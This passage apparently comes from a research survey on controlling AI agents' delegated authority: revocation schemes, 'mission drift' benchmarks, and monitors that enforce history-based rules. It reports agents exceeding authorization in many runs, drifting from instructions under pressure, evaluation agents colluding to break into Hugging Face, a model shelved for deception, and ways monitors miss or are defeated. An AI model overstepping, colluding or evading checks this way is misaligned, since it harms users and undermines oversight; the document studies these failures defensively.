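Most tasks don't justify this much machinery, and short leases are the simplest alternative. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 as rights that lapse unless renewed, and a five-minute access token works similarly. The shorter the lease, the more agents depend on the server that renews it. With five-minute leases, 1,000 agents would need about 12,000 renewals an hour, and an authorization server outage longer than five minutes would stop them all. Zhu and Wang accept an expired lease as evidence only if the service has a trustworthy clock and the lease also covers any work derived from it.

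Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, shortens the delay further without requiring services to contact a central server. A parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat. Its sub-agents must include a recent heartbeat whenever they authenticate, and the service checks it with a stored public key and its own clock. If somebody stops the coordinating agent, its heartbeats stop, and soon every agent below it loses access. The longest delay is

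F + H + ε

where F is the maximum permitted age of a heartbeat, H is the interval between heartbeats and ε allows for differences between clocks. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, Deochake gives a worst case of 40 seconds, compared with an hour for a one-hour OAuth token. In a test with 49 agents in four levels, all of them lost access within the calculated limit. The method added 0.71% to the total time of tool calls by agents using GPT-4o mini.

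With heartbeats, a service can't tell a broken connection from a revocation. If the coordinating agent loses its connection for a minute, the agents below it stop even though nobody cancelled the task. Deochake reduces these mistaken stops with heartbeats prepared in advance, grace periods and several delivery routes, and reports a wrongful refusal rate of 0.01% under extreme packet loss. Longer grace periods presumably also give a cancelled agent more time to act. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats until every service receives notice to reject that key. A coordinating agent that handles two tasks would need separate heartbeats for each, or cancelling one would stop both.

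*Agent-ZTA* takes another approach, which is to reduce what an agent may do before anyone formally revokes its credentials. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the authority an agent received, D, from the part it can use at time t, E(t), with

E(t) ⊆ D

A trusted policy service computes E(t) for each request from the reported condition of the agents in the chain. If a monitor reports that the coordinating agent may have been compromised, the reconciliation agent could lose permission to make payments but keep permission to read invoices. Warnings can also affect agents further up the chain. If the reconciliation agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions, the policy can restrict the procurement agent's work on the same task without affecting its other tasks.

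Khan and Syed's design would suit the compliance officer who wanted to pause a financial task while she investigated, because the agent can regain its permissions without new credentials. The service refuses a request if a required report is missing or out of date, so a faulty monitor can stop legitimate work. The design also relies on someone else to detect that an agent is in trouble. Khan and Syed present rules and worked examples but no measurements.

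| Measure | What can still happen after the decision to stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute leases | New requests for up to five minutes (longer if the service reuses old decisions), and all accepted work | Frequent renewals; a longer server outage stops everyone |
| Heartbeats every 10 seconds | New requests for up to 40 seconds, and all accepted work | A lost connection to the parent stops its sub-agents |
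| *Agent-ZTA* | Requests until the warning reaches the policy service, and all accepted work | A check on every request; missing reports block legitimate work |
| Root-scoped quiescence | Only operations committed before the fences, each with a receipt | Every service must take part; one silent service prevents a certificate |

None of the first three would have stopped the queued export. A short lease is probably enough for reading documents or drafting messages. A company that lets agents move money or export customer data should also require a check when each job leaves the queue, even if it doesn't ask for a certificate.

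### What providers would have to offer

A company can do part of this itself. Khan, who tested the stop controls in agent frameworks, has published the external gate from that work as a package that developers can install. Such a gate can block an agent's next action, but it can't reach a payment that is already inside the provider's system. For that, the provider would have to offer:

- a record of which mission and epoch each accepted job depends on, kept until the job finishes;
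- a command that fences off one mission at the last point where the provider can still prevent an effect;
- a complete list of what remains under that mission, or a final receipt for each job;
- an enforced expiry date for work that it can't list or recall;
- a unique identifier and a reported outcome for every job it passes to another company.

Part of the first item already exists, since tokens in both AAuth and Mission-Bound OAuth identify the mission. The provider would still need to store that identifier with the job instead of discarding it after the first check. Keeping the evidence also takes some engineering, because recording confirmations from 1,024 gateways one at a time took 3.8 seconds in tests by Liu and colleagues, who expect a production system to need batching.

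Agents must also be able to reach these controls through the tools they use. GitHub gives programs the option to merge a code change only if it is still the exact version that someone reviewed. The official GitHub tool for agents that Santos-Grueiro tested left out that option, and it merged a version that had changed after the review. In a wider check of 20 operations, the versions offered to agents kept the relevant control in 11, omitted it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different point in the process in five. A payment provider could likewise build a good fence that agents and their supervisors are unable to use.

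With these controls, the provider could tell the company definitively whether it had released the $400 reserved for Acme or paid it to Acme before the fence, and could supply the receipt if it had paid.

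## How can an agent leave its mission when every step is permitted?

An agent could still do a job that nobody asked for even if the company gave it a precise authority set, narrowed that set correctly at every hand-off and stopped cancelled work promptly. In McGuinness's example, an analyst asks an agent for a due diligence report on a company her firm may buy. The report sets out what a buyer should know before making an offer. The agent is allowed to read the company's public filings, outside analysts' reports and the firm's own database of deals, and it needs all three.

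Midway through the run, the agent starts connecting entries in the deal database with outside news in ways the analyst hadn't expected. It then drafts sections that mix the firm's confidential deal strategy with public market data. The agent had authority for each lookup, each lookup fits some plausible reading of the task, and the log is in order. But the analyst never approved a document that combines confidential strategy with public data.

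Mission drift occurs when a run departs from what the person wanted although each step is within the granted authority, meaning what the agent's tokens and permissions allow. That authority can be much wider than what the person had in mind. Bucci and colleagues include mission drift among five ways in which the governance of delegated authority fails. An instruction can violate the person's intent even when it is valid and has been correctly authorized and executed.

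### Drift and its neighbours

Other failures can look similar from the outside:

| Failure | Example in the due diligence task | Would a check on each request catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding permissions | The agent tries to open salary records that its token doesn't cover | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a filing tells the agent to send the report to an outsider | Only if the agent lacks permission to send it |
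| Plain error | The agent copies a revenue figure from the wrong year | No, but the agent is still doing the right task |
| Mission drift | The agent works the deal strategy into the market analysis | No |

Drift is hardest to distinguish from error. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes drift as beginning when the agent loses track of the original goal, after which it may continue confidently. Drift is not a crash, and it is more than a hallucinated answer, but a single misreading early in a run can start it.

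Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, use a broader term, the authorization-execution gap, for any divergence between what a person intends to authorize and what the agent does. They trace it to three sources: incomplete instructions, material the agent reads during the run that redirects it, and limits that get lost as work passes between stages and agents. The second source includes prompt injection, which is not part of mission drift. They exclude cases where the agent only plans badly or picks the wrong tool.

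Wu and colleagues answer the objection that this is only a new label for known failures by arguing that the same leak can come from any of the three sources, and that each source needs a different remedy. That seems right, but their position paper doesn't test whether two investigators would trace the same failure to the same source. In one of their own examples, all three sources contribute. The idea has nevertheless spread. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), which is about coding agents whose authority exceeds their mandate, calls it the closest academic concept to its own.

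### Why checking each request isn't enough

Write P for the set of requests that the agent's authority permits, and W for the set of runs that the person would accept. A service that checks each request separately accepts a run r₁, r₂, …, rₙ whenever

rᵢ ∈ P for every i

It therefore accepts every sequence of permitted requests. Mission drift is a run that passes this test but isn't in W. With 20 permitted requests, there are about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences. Most would be pointless rather than harmful, but the analyst would want very few of them.

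Narrower permissions make P smaller, but they can't always separate the wanted runs from the unwanted ones. Suppose the analyst would accept either of these:

1. The agent reads the market data, then writes a market chapter that outside advisers will see.
2. The agent reads the deal strategy, then writes a private memo for the firm's negotiators.

To allow both runs, the services have to permit all four requests, which also lets the agent read the deal strategy and then write the market chapter. Forbidding any one request would block a run she wants, so the check has to depend on what the agent did earlier.

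A service could also inspect the chapter's text and might catch a paragraph copied from the database. But a sentence such as "an offer above $40 a share would be hard to justify" could have come from an analyst's published report or from the deal strategy. Logs have a similar limit. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes a way to record which delegation each action belongs to, but deliberately leaves out intent.

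The ten $499 accounting entries, which are each below the $500 ceiling, are a simpler case of the same problem. A limit on the running total would stop them because the unwanted combination is easy to describe, but nobody can list in advance every mixture of sources that the analyst would reject.

### Trading stocks under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran early experiments on what they call goal drift. An agent managed a simulated investment fund for 30 quarters, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it held. It could buy stocks that served either goal, so it could abandon its own goal without exceeding its permissions. The agent then received news articles and emails from the fund's stakeholders and employees with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

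The drift score measures how much the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. If the share is 80% in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them that the goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

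In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its emissions goal, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, when its record had reached roughly 70,000 words. The agents were worse at selling stocks that no longer fitted the goal than at not buying more of them.

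Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain much of it. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that models tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, though, an agent that has spent fifty steps combining confidential and public sources will tend to keep doing so.

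*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with firm instructions and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, the models showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations. Steady pressure against one clearly stated goal is no longer much of a problem in this setting, although choosing between two kinds of stock is far simpler than writing a due diligence report.

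Very long runs may be different. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to the model's context window filling up.

### Uneven drift in coding agents

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied this question in software projects. Each agent received 12 programming requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, for example to skip a repeated login check because it slowed the program down. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice from the legal department. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with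 ten runs in each condition.

GPT-5 mini broke the instruction to skip the login check in all ten runs by the ninth request. When the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it drifted little. When told to keep personal data intact, it never broke the instruction without comments, but did so nearly constantly when comments urged it to anonymize the data. Haiku 4.5 also drifted mostly towards privacy and security, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

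These agents disobeyed an explicit instruction, while in the analyst's slightly different case nobody had said anything about mixing the sources. But these agents' permissions also allowed what they did, and the drift built up over the run. GPT-5 mini complied on the first request but not on the ninth, so testing only the first would have been misleading.

### Extra steps on everyday tasks

More recent experiments use ordinary office and personal tasks, and count actions that the software allowed but the user didn't authorize. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 short tasks from 44 documented cases of real agents overstepping, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. In one task, a user asks for this quarter's target figure, which is in the agent's workspace. One agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

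They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three agent frameworks, 6,864 runs in all. Agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, framework and amount of reasoning. Among runs that completed the task, it was 19.1%, so a finished job was no sign that the agent had stayed within bounds. Three comparisons stand out:

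| Comparison | Runs that went beyond the authorization |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or a malicious instruction, on matched tasks | 23.5% or 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The second row is the best evidence that drift is a separate problem from prompt injection. Developers have trained models to distrust hostile text, but an old note or a colleague's message contains none. The third row is harder to interpret because the agents chose when to ask, and the simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, which real users don't always do. The difference did remain after Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task.

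Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates in tasks that tempt the agent. Each of their 648 tasks has a sufficient but laborious route and a useful shortcut that the user never authorized. Asked to draft a follow-up email, for instance, an agent might search a manager's mailbox for background when the contact record it already has would be enough. No attacker is involved. These are four of the 13 models:

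| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely drifted because it rarely made much progress. Drift wasn't necessary for most tasks, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of those analysed. Agents mostly drifted by gathering too much data early in the run. Later, they more often widened the task or continued after it should have ended.

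The 57% and 61% figures don't predict how often agents drift in normal use. Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, and they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. Qwen3.6 35B made half of those trial runs, which may be one reason it has the highest rate. Human reviewers found problems with the permitted route in 30% of the 20 tasks they checked.

Agents are more likely to exceed their task when its limits are vague or unstated. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested requests to banking, health and other personal services at three levels of precision, while keeping the data that the agent needed the same. Agents fetched almost exactly what they needed when the request was precise, such as "check my balance", but made 2.7 times as many lookups as necessary when it was vague. In a coding benchmark described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security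 Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the sentence that stated the authorized scope raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%.

*OverAct* offers a simple explanation based on costs. Let m be the cost of missing a lookup that the task needed, u the cost of making an unnecessary one, and θ the probability that a given lookup is needed. Making the lookup has the lower expected cost when

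θ > u / (m + u)

If missing something is nine times as bad as looking unnecessarily, the agent should make any lookup that has more than a 10% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many lookups meet that threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues don't claim that models calculate this, but the formula fits their results. It also points to a conflict of interest in how developers evaluate agents, because an incomplete answer lowers the agent's score while the user bears the loss of privacy.

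### What gets lost at a hand-off

Suppose the analyst's agent delegates the market chapter to a second agent with the brief "write up everything we know about the company's market position". The brief fairly summarizes one part of the job but leaves out who will read the chapter and which material is confidential, so the second agent can follow it perfectly and still produce the wrong document.

Wu and colleagues describe the mechanism in more detail. The person's authorization doesn't automatically pass to the next agent. That agent receives a brief written by another program, and has to work out afresh what the task is and where its limits lie. In their example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250:

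1. A planning agent picks an 8 a.m. flight, which meets the condition on time.
2. A ranking agent chooses an economy ticket listed at $235, which meets the condition on class.
3. A booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. It checks that the seat is available and that the payment goes through, but nobody has given it the budget.

Alice pays $263. Each stage did its job acceptably, but none compared the final price with all three of her conditions. This loss would have been fairly easy to prevent, because a $250 limit in the payment token would have stopped the charge. A rule that keeps the deal strategy confidential is much harder to write into a token.

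These losses compound quickly. If each of Alice's three conditions had a 90% chance of surviving each of the two hand-offs, independently of the others, all three would reach the booking service only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The 90% is illustrative, since none of these experiments measured how often a condition survives when one agent rewrites a task for another.

An agent can also put its own role ahead of the overall goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that keeps rejecting results that already meet the goal, because its job is to accept only answers beyond doubt. The reconciliation agent in the onboarding chain risks the opposite error of acting too readily, because its job is to clear differences between invoices and the ledger, and it can clear one by paying an invoice.

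The nearest experimental evidence comes from Menon and colleagues, who had newer models take over the investment fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters. Models that had resisted the pressure on their own often continued the drift they inherited. Over the next ten quarters, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder test with a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. Several models recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the holdings GPT-4o mini had left them.

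The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to order a queue of patients and most models recovered. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue leaves less room for interpretation than managing a fund. Good behaviour may also carry over between models. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

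These models inherited a complete record, including the original instructions. An agent in a delegation chain often gets only a short brief, so it doesn't see the earlier agent's bad example, but it can't look up the goal either. The larger benchmarks don't resolve this, since Cao and colleagues tested single agents and say they did not measure delegation to sub-agents.

An agent working alone can lose its instructions in the same way. *The Horizon Gap* identifies compaction, in which a long conversation is condensed, as one mechanism behind drift. Summer Yue blamed compaction for her deleted emails.

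### Two cases at OpenAI

This kind of behaviour can lead a developer to hold back a product. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

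"Trouble staying within authorized tasks" could mean mission drift, breaking explicit limits, or both. The report also gives no rates, so it is better evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the problem than of how common drift is.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organization METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. This was not drift, because no reading of the agents' authority covered entering another company's systems.

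Drift and a break-in can start the same way, though. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, so a side question had displaced the assigned task. Whether the agent then drifts or breaks in depends partly on where that question leads. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models on security tasks where the only way to reach the goal was sometimes to cross a limit the user had stated. The models crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Stronger barriers are the obvious response to such cases, but they would not help the analyst, whose agent never encountered a barrier.

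### Is some drift just useful initiative?

People often value an assistant who does more than the literal request. If the analyst's agent found a note in the deal database saying her firm had rejected the same company two years ago because of its accounts, she would want to know. A benchmark that counts every unrequested step as a failure would penalize the agent for finding and reporting the note.

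*OverAct* distinguishes what the user's words strictly require, what that user would like, and what the organization's rules allow. Its scores measure only the first, and Zhang, Wan and colleagues accept that an extra lookup may be welcome. When they asked people to judge the extra lookups, most were rated unwanted or neutral, especially after precise requests. Individual preferences still matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget as overreach, but some travellers would be glad of the help.

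Some of the drift in the experiments looks like an improvement, because few people would want an agent to follow the instructions it drifted from. The coding agents had instructions to write passwords into a program's source code and to leave personal data unprotected. The emergency-room agents had instructions to put insured patients first, so a model that drifted was giving priority to the sickest.

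But an agent that departs from bad instructions because of a persuasive comment may depart from good ones for the same reason. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to edit the code could invent a security concern to override a legitimate instruction. Initiative is also safer when the user still makes the decision. If the agent reports the note about the rejected deal separately, or openly refuses to store passwords in the code, the user finds out and can respond. She has no such chance if the agent works the deal strategy into the market chapter, even if the result is useful.

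### When the person's goal changes

The set W of acceptable runs can also change. Halfway through, the analyst might read a draft and decide that she does want the firm's strategy compared with the market data. The same chapter would then be what she asked for, and an agent that kept to the original description would fail her.

Some models keep pursuing their old goal after their instructions change. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Making agents stick more firmly to their first instructions could therefore reduce drift but make them worse at following a person who changes the goal.

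It can also be unclear whether the person has changed the goal. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes people using language models for penetration tests, in which a client hires testers to look for weaknesses in agreed systems. In one session, the model suggested a network outside the agreed scope as a possible next step, and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as authorization and continued even after recognizing that the network was not in the original scope.

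The participant had agreed to a suggestion, perhaps without realizing that it extended the job. The participant could not have extended it alone, since permission to test a network has to come from its owner. Similarly, the analyst is free to ask for a different report, but releasing the deal strategy to outside advisers may not be her decision.

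## What can detect or limit drift during a run?

Every step of a drifting run is permitted, so software can catch the drift only by considering several steps together. This works well when someone has listed the forbidden combinations of actions in advance. Judging whether an unforeseen combination still serves the task is much harder. In real use, Claude Code's classifier missed about one overreaching action in six.

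### Watching only the kinds of action

The simplest method ignores what documents say and records only what sort of thing the agent does. Mishra and Sharad define the envelope of a delegation as the set of all combinations

(tool class, action, resource class, sensitivity label)

that occur under that delegation or under any further delegation made from it. They define drift as growth in this set without a new approval to match. A company chooses which kinds of growth to monitor, such as a first write, a new class of resource or a more sensitive label. A simple detector would treat the early part of a run as the baseline, then flag any high-impact combination outside it unless somebody had approved wider authority.

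Here is how that might work for the due diligence report, with the first three steps as the baseline:

| Step | What the agent does | Combination in the log | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a public filing | web, read, document, public | Baseline |
| 2 | Reads a record in the deal database | database, read, record, confidential | Baseline |
| 3 | Writes an outline of the report | files, write, document, confidential | Baseline |
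| 4 | Reads eleven more deal records | database, read, record, confidential | No |
| 5 | Writes the market chapter, drawing on the deal strategy | files, write, document, confidential | No |
| 6 | Posts the chapter in a channel that outside advisers can read | messaging, share, document, confidential | Yes |

The detector flags step 6, and would flag it even if a sub-agent had posted the chapter. But the agent drifted at step 5, where the log contains nothing new. If the analyst sent the finished report to the advisers herself, step 6 would never happen and the detector would raise no alarm.

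The method can miss drift in other ways. Its basic vocabulary has only four actions (read, write, share and invoke), so opening a supplier account and paying the supplier could both appear as a write to the finance system, although companies can add more specific actions. A baseline taken from the early steps includes any drift that has already happened, and in one of the benchmarks from the previous section, agents mostly overreached early, by gathering too much data.

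The log must also record, as each action happens, which delegation it belongs to. Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can reliably work this out afterwards from ordinary logs, because the same log can fit several assignments of actions to delegations. For example, if the reconciliation agent is handling the onboarding and the month-end close at the same time, a look at the ledger could belong to either.

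An envelope can grow for good reasons too, such as when an agent finds it needs another tool. Mishra and Sharad intend the flag as a prompt for human review. Their experiments covered attribution, overhead and the effort needed to investigate a log, but not the drift detector, so nobody knows how often it would catch drift or raise a false alarm.

### Permissions that depend on earlier actions

A service can also change what it allows according to what the agent has already done. Take the rule "no external message after reading confidential data". Software needs to remember only one fact to enforce it:

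```
start: confidential_read = no
when the agent reads confidential data: set confidential_read = yes
when the agent tries to send an external message:
    allow it if confidential_read = no, otherwise refuse
```

Unlike ordinary permissions, such a rule can allow the runs the analyst wants and block the one she doesn't. A ban on writing the market chapter after reading the deal strategy allows both the chapter and the private memo, but stops the agent from mixing the strategy into the chapter. If she wants both documents from one run, the agent has to write the chapter first.

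*Bounded Agents* applies this idea to whole delegation chains. A gateway outside the model records the types of action taken in a session, and hand-offs to sub-agents don't reset the record. The company supplies a list of forbidden pairs of action types, and the gateway refuses any action that would complete a pair. The company can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more types, to block attacks with an intermediate step, such as reading a document, copying it to a new file and then sending the file.

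A forbidden pair applies in either order. If reading and external sending form a forbidden pair, an agent that begins by emailing Acme a greeting can't read a document for the rest of the session. Unless "read confidential" and "read public" are separate types, reading a public filing would also block the email. A company can exempt a pair for a task that needs both actions, but only before the session starts.

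*Bounded Agents* proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions. When the agent requests the second action of a pair, the gateway refuses because the first is already on record. The proof assumes that the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway considers one action at a time.

The tests show how much depends on a complete list:

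| Test | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 544 data-stealing cases, complete list | 100% succeeded | 0% |
| The same cases, one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| 510 cases where a single action does the harm | 100% | 60.4% |

In another test of 609 combinations of task and attack, the software inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the type of task, but none succeeded with it. The test covered attacks rather than drift, but the gateway applies the same rule whatever the reason for the agent's request.

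The protection lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest setting and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. An agent can also get around the rules by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the record covers only a single session.

Running totals are another useful form of memory. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced the failures to 20. A guard that tracked the total prevented all of them and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

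### When the outcome of an earlier request is unknown

What an agent may do next can also depend on whether its last request took effect. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, address the lost confirmation that can lead an agent to pay a supplier twice. Their system works as follows:

1. The user approves a list of specific actions. When the agent wants to carry one out, the system reserves one use of that approval.
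2. Just before the provider acts, the system checks that the request still matches the approved one and that any relevant records at the provider haven't changed.
3. If the provider's reply gets lost, the reservation stays in place and the agent can't obtain a replacement.
4. The system allows one replacement only after establishing that the first request had no effect and that the provider will refuse it if it arrives late.

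When attackers fully controlled the agent, the system blocked all 44 of their action sequences and allowed all 44 matching legitimate sequences. In 210 trials using the payment company Stripe's test mode, every result matched the prediction.

An exact list limits how far an agent can drift, but it also blocks ordinary work. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks without the system and 20 with it, and Qwen3 Max went from 42 to 25. Across the two models, 38 failures occurred only with the system, and in 33 of these the agent had called an approved function with inputs that were not on the list. In a separate experiment, Tong and colleagues tried a looser list that approved types of action, each up to three times. The models completed 22 and 26 tasks with this list, compared with 12 and 17 with the exact list in the same experiment. None of the experiment's 864 attack runs caused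 harm.

These lists came from the benchmark's own correct solutions. Tong and colleagues don't try to infer what a user wants, so in practice somebody would have to write a good list first. The system does little about an agent that drifts within an overly broad list.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

These guards all watch a run as it happens and can block its next step. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what monitors of this kind can and can't enforce. A rule must meet two conditions:

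- each run either keeps or breaks the rule by itself, whatever the agent might have done in other runs;
- a run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing the agent does later can repair it.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Rules based on an agent's history can meet both conditions, and Basin et al. (2012) place history-based access control in this class. Many things a person wants from an agent don't belong there:

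| What the person wants | Can a monitor watching one run enforce exactly this? |
|---|---|
| No external message after reading confidential data | Yes |
| Adjustments of no more than $5,000 in total | Yes |
| The agent eventually reconciles every invoice | No: an unfinished run could always still finish |
| The deal strategy has no influence on the market chapter | No: the answer depends on what the agent would have written otherwise |
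| The report is what the analyst wanted | Only if somebody can turn this into a rule that meets both conditions |

A company can often enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, blocking all external messages after a confidential read stops the agent from sending secrets in a later message, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider warns that this problem can be serious, since a rule that forbids everything would technically satisfy any such policy. Overblocking of this kind partly explains why agents failed to complete some tasks in the *Bounded Agents* tests.

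Pandey and colleagues apply Schneider's result to agents. In their main example, an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but must not let its suggestions depend on why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are both free, so both messages look fine, but the assistant's choice depends on why she is busy.

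Write A(t) for the information that the task allows the agent to use in run t, and O(t) for what it discloses. With the same task and instructions, the rule for any two runs t and t′ is:

if A(t) = A(t′), then O(t) = O(t′)

A single run can't break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. So a monitor that looks at one run at a time can't detect any violations without also raising false alarms, however good its model is.

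Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models as judges, each on ten scenarios repeated three times. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked anything. The ninth blocked something in 3 of 30 trials, and in 1 of 30 trials of a harmless version. When the judges saw both runs together, eight caught the violation every time and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

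The market chapter is also hard to check, because its text alone may not reveal whether the agent used the deal strategy. The analyst's firm could run the task again with a different strategy in the database and see whether the chapter changes. But language models vary their wording between runs, so a single comparison wouldn't show whether the strategy caused the change, and a larger sample would give only statistical evidence. It looks easier to prevent the influence by having a separate agent write the chapter without access to the deal database. This works only if that agent's brief doesn't contain the strategy either.

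Some drift is easier to spot. If an agent searches a manager's mailbox to draft a routine email, the user can see from that run alone that something is wrong. The obstacle in this case is that nobody wrote a rule against the search.

### Comparing the run with the goal

Software can try to make up for a missing rule by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. According to Zhou and Zhang, one such system, Task Shield, tests whether an action contributes to the user's task. They point out that an action can be relevant without being permitted. For example, paying a deposit could help onboard a supplier, but the user may not have authorized it.

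The comparison can use fixed rules. *Bounded Agents* supplements the user's goal with lists of relevant resources and actions and explicit prohibitions, all fixed before the run. Checking against these reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that changed records or created false ones from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 12 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the agent created an unwanted calendar event during a task that legitimately involved the same type of action.

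A model can make finer distinctions. Claude Code's classifier has stopped several actions at Anthropic that look like drift. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that Claude then found a safer way to continue or checked with the user.

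Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. However, users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the sessions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. This weakness matters more for drift than for most other failures, because agents overstep most when requests are vague. Deliberate wording can also defeat such checks, as happened with the intent check in *SentinelAgent*.

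### False alarms over a long run

A low false-alarm rate can still cause a lot of interruptions. If each ordinary step has a probability f of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Other rates give:

| False alarms per step | Ordinary 20-step runs interrupted | Ordinary 200-step runs interrupted |
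|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 83% | Nearly all |
| 0.4% | 8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 0.4% is the overall false-alarm rate for Claude Code's classifier. Its first pass wrongly flags about 8.5% of real actions, according to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, for example when an unusual project keeps triggering the same mistake. The monitor would then interrupt fewer runs than the formula predicts, but some of those runs much more often.

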